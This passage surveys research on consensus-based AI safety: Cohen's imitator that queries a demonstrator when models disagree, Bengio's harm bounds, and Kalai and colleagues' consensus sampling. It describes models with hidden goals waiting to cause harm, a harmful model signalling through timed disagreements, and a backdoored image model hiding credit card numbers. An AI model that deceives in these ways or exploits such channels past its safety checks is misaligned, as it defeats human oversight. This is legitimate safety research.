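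In a toy test, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, and there were 531,441 possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,300 steps in each run required a recommendation, so the imitator handled about 96 percent of those steps alone.

The guarantees assume that one of the models is exactly right. If that model has prior probability w, it stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, this probability is at least 99 percent. As long as the model stays there, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues also bound the sum of the cubed probabilities that the imitator asks for help, which proves that it asks less and less often. For the restaurant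 example, this bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to show how soon the requests become rare.

Cohen announced the result in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that training might produce a model with its own goals, which imitates the demonstrator accurately until it has an opportunity to do harm. If the leading set also contains an accurate model without such goals, their predictions differ at that moment and the imitator queries the demonstrator.

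A commenter pointed out that the imitator could need to ask a very large number of questions. If there are N equally likely models and each wrong one is wrong at a different step, each question eliminates only one model, so the imitator may need about N questions. Another commenter proposed relaxing the requirement that all models agree. Suppose all harmful models together have prior probability at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. For yes-or-no decisions by a predictable person, the imitator can answer whenever the models on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, because removing the harmful models would not change which side has more weight. It can also answer when all the remaining models agree.

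This takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. Each early question removes about half of the remaining probability. Once only about ε is left, each question removes at least one model of probability δ or more. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, the total is about a thousand questions. But nobody knows the ratio ε/δ for a realistic prior, and values as high as 2¹⁰⁰ are quite possible, according to a reply in the same discussion.

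Allowing several mistakes reduces the number of abstentions even more than allowing one. For a finite class H, *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an algorithm that makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. With a million hypotheses and five allowed mistakes, it abstains at most 60 times.

### Whether separate training runs would share a flaw

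Alignment researcher Abram Demski doubted that the consensus approach could carry over to deep learning. He argued in an online exchange with Cohen that deep learning follows a gradient from one hypothesis to the next, while a consensus rule has to compare many hypotheses at once. Training and running N networks takes N times as much computation as one, and N might have to be very large.

Cohen had suggested keeping track of the runner-up hypotheses, since any learner has to consider many before it settles on one. Demski replied that the earlier stages of a training run are too similar to the final network to provide an independent check. They are also worse at the task, so many of their disagreements with the final network would be uninformative. Separate runs starting from new random weights would be better, but the same training procedure might produce the same flaw nearly every time.

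One dissenting network triggers a question, so the consensus rule needs only one network without the flaw, provided it predicts well enough to stay in the leading set. By the sample-size formula, if one run in 100 avoids the flaw, 299 independent runs will include such a network with 95 percent probability. If only one in a trillion does, about three trillion runs are needed for the same probability. The ensembles in which every network gave the same wrong label support Demski's concern, although those were ordinary errors and not hidden goals.

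Cohen argued that the theory reduces the problem to extracting diverse models from a neural network, which may be hard but is a clear problem to work on. Cohen did not recommend doing this by training enormous numbers of copies, and said that failing to find a solution in a few hours is no reason to give up. Demski answered that other researchers had spent much longer on the approach before judging it fruitless. Methods that reward networks for disagreeing attempt the kind of extraction Cohen had in mind, but none guarantees that the networks it finds include one without the flaw.

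Demski worried mainly that a harmful model could send signals to people by choosing when to disagree, since disagreement makes the imitator ask for help. Cohen replied that a model that disagrees wrongly loses its place in the posterior, so it can do this only once. Choosing one moment out of a million steps conveys about 20 bits, which Cohen thought too little to be dangerous. Demski preferred not to rely on any such channel being safe.

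Cohen seems right that diverse-model extraction is a well-posed problem. But Demski's objection applies to the method people can use now, retraining the same architecture on the same data.

### Rejecting an action if a plausible theory predicts harm

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio proposes rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. Under this rule, the hypotheses need to agree only on whether the action is safe. A program applies the rule by searching for a hypothesis whose posterior probability, multiplied by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, exceeds a threshold. For example, if a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.001 and harm is 90 percent likely under it, the product is 0.0009, so a threshold of 0.0001 would block the action.

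The threshold excludes far-fetched hypotheses, which could block everything if agreement had to be unanimous. But which hypotheses it excludes depends on how we define a hypothesis. A single setting of real-valued weights has probability zero, so for neural networks a hypothesis has to be a group of similar settings. If 10,000 small groups each have probability 0.00001 and all predict certain harm, none of them reaches the threshold, although their combined probability is 10 percent.

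In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for a list of theories, possibly infinite, that includes the true one. They select the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough independent data from a fixed source, the true theory has the highest posterior. The selected theory's product is at least as high as the true theory's, so it must predict at least as much harm, and its prediction is an upper bound on the real risk.

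For example, suppose the true theory has posterior probability 0.6 and predicts harm with probability 0.02, while a rival has posterior probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5. Multiplying each theory's two probabilities gives 0.012 and 0.05, so the program uses the rival's estimate of 0.5, which is above the true 0.02. With too little data, the estimate can be too low. If the true theory has posterior probability 0.1 and predicts 0.5, while a rival has 0.9 and predicts 0.1, the products are 0.05 and 0.09. The program then estimates the risk at 0.1, a fifth of the true figure. The theorem guarantees that the bound eventually holds, but it doesn't provide a way to tell when it has started to hold. The proof also requires a countable set of distinct theories, and networks with real-valued weights do not form one.

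Computing the posterior exactly is intractable, so Bengio would train a large neural network to approximate it. The most serious danger is that the approximation misses a mode, giving almost no probability to a plausible hypothesis. Sampling from the approximation would not reveal the error. If the true posterior gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and the approximation gives it 10⁻⁹, even a million samples will almost certainly miss it. Bengio suggests searching beyond the hypotheses to which the network already assigns high probability, and making sure to include theories from the scientific literature. Any modes still missing would then mostly be theories that people have also missed.

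The latest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), presents a formal argument that a predictor trained to approximate the posterior need not develop goals of its own. The argument covers only the predictor, which people could still build into a system that pursues goals.

### Sampling only where models overlap

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the posterior altogether. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their method applies to models that produce text or images and can also calculate how likely they were to produce any given output:

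1. Choose one of the k models at random and let it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives this output. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise, start again.
4. After R failed attempts, abstain.

Suppose two safe models assign probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003 to an output, while a malicious third model assigns it 0.9. The ratio is 0.0002 divided by about 0.3, so the method accepts this output less than 0.1 percent of the time.

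In a single attempt, the probability of producing and accepting an output equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Over R attempts, the probability of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safe models. This holds for every definition of "unsafe", even if nobody can recognize an unsafe output, so it is useful against harms that are hard to detect, such as a secret message hidden in an image. In a 2025 talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai acknowledged that the guarantee means little when even the better models produce unsafe outputs about 5 percent of the time, because multiplying that by ten leaves no protection.

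How often the method abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model assigns to that output. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This bound is 35 percent for R = 10 and 0.5 percent for R = 50, but the larger R also makes the limit on risk five times as high. If the models have no outputs in common, the method always abstains.

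For long texts, the overlap can be tiny even when the models are similar. Suppose two models each make a series of independent choices between two words, and one picks the first word 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice but less than two in a billion for 1,000 choices. A yes-or-no decision doesn't have this problem.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on two copies of an image model and a third version modified to hide a credit card number in every picture. Picking one of the three at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images for 30 prompts, and with R = 4 it never abstained. The test confirmed that the method works as intended, but the two safe models were identical and so overlapped completely. It didn't show whether separately trained models overlap enough.

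A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces abstentions. When every attempt fails the acceptance test, its method flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected outputs.

Retrained copies of one network would probably overlap more than models from different developers, but would also be more likely to share a flaw. If more than k − s of the models are unsafe on some prompt, the guarantee provides no useful protection for that prompt. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, already work on many different models.

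### When no hypothesis is right

A class of classifiers rarely contains one that exactly matches the process that produced real data, but a learner can still try to match the best one in the class. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) describes a method that keeps every classifier whose training error is within a certain margin of the lowest, and answers only when they all agree. The margin is wide enough that the set very probably includes the classifier with the lowest true error. When it does, every answer matches that classifier's answer, which may still be wrong, for example if the class contains only rules about brightness.

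For straight lines in the plane and 97.5 percent confidence, Wiener and El-Yaniv's formula requires a margin of about 90 percentage points with 1,000 examples, so almost every line qualifies. With a million examples, the margin is about 4 points. A class with a VC dimension of a million would need about 300 billion examples to reach a 4-point margin. These are worst-case figures, and Wiener and El-Yaniv used a less strict approximation in their experiments.

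Researchers check for agreement by adding the new input to the training data with each label in turn, as in the noise-free case, and comparing the lowest possible training error in each case. If the two errors differ by more than the margin, every classifier in the set gives the label with the lower error. But finding these errors is hard when no classifier fits the data perfectly, even for linear classifiers.

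Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extended KWIK learning to classes that can only approximate the truth and found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person has to provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for a linear class. If it doubled with each dimension, 20 dimensions would take about a million labels. Part of the difficulty is that a small error is no longer enough to eliminate a hypothesis.

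For methods based on the posterior, Bengio and colleagues note that probability will concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. A theory can be the closest by this measure and still be badly wrong about a rare catastrophe, because rare events contribute little to it.

The posterior may also fail to settle on one model. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two models in the class give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Each head makes the second model 1.5 times as likely relative to the first, and each tail does the reverse. Once heads lead by 35, the first model has less than a millionth of the probability. A lead of that size is common after about 1,200 flips. With α = 10⁻⁶, the imitator's leading set would then exclude the first model, and over a long enough run each model would repeatedly drop out and return. If the class also included the correct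 model, with a prior probability of one third, the chance of that model ever dropping out would be at most three in a million.

Demski raised this problem in the exchange with Cohen. If every model lacks some information, the only harmless one could drop out of the leading set just because its gap happened to matter, leaving only harmful models, which could then agree. Cohen replied that an intelligent learner would combine models that contain different information. That is plausible, but the theorems assume a fixed class of models that contains the truth, so they don't cover a learner that creates new hypotheses as it goes.
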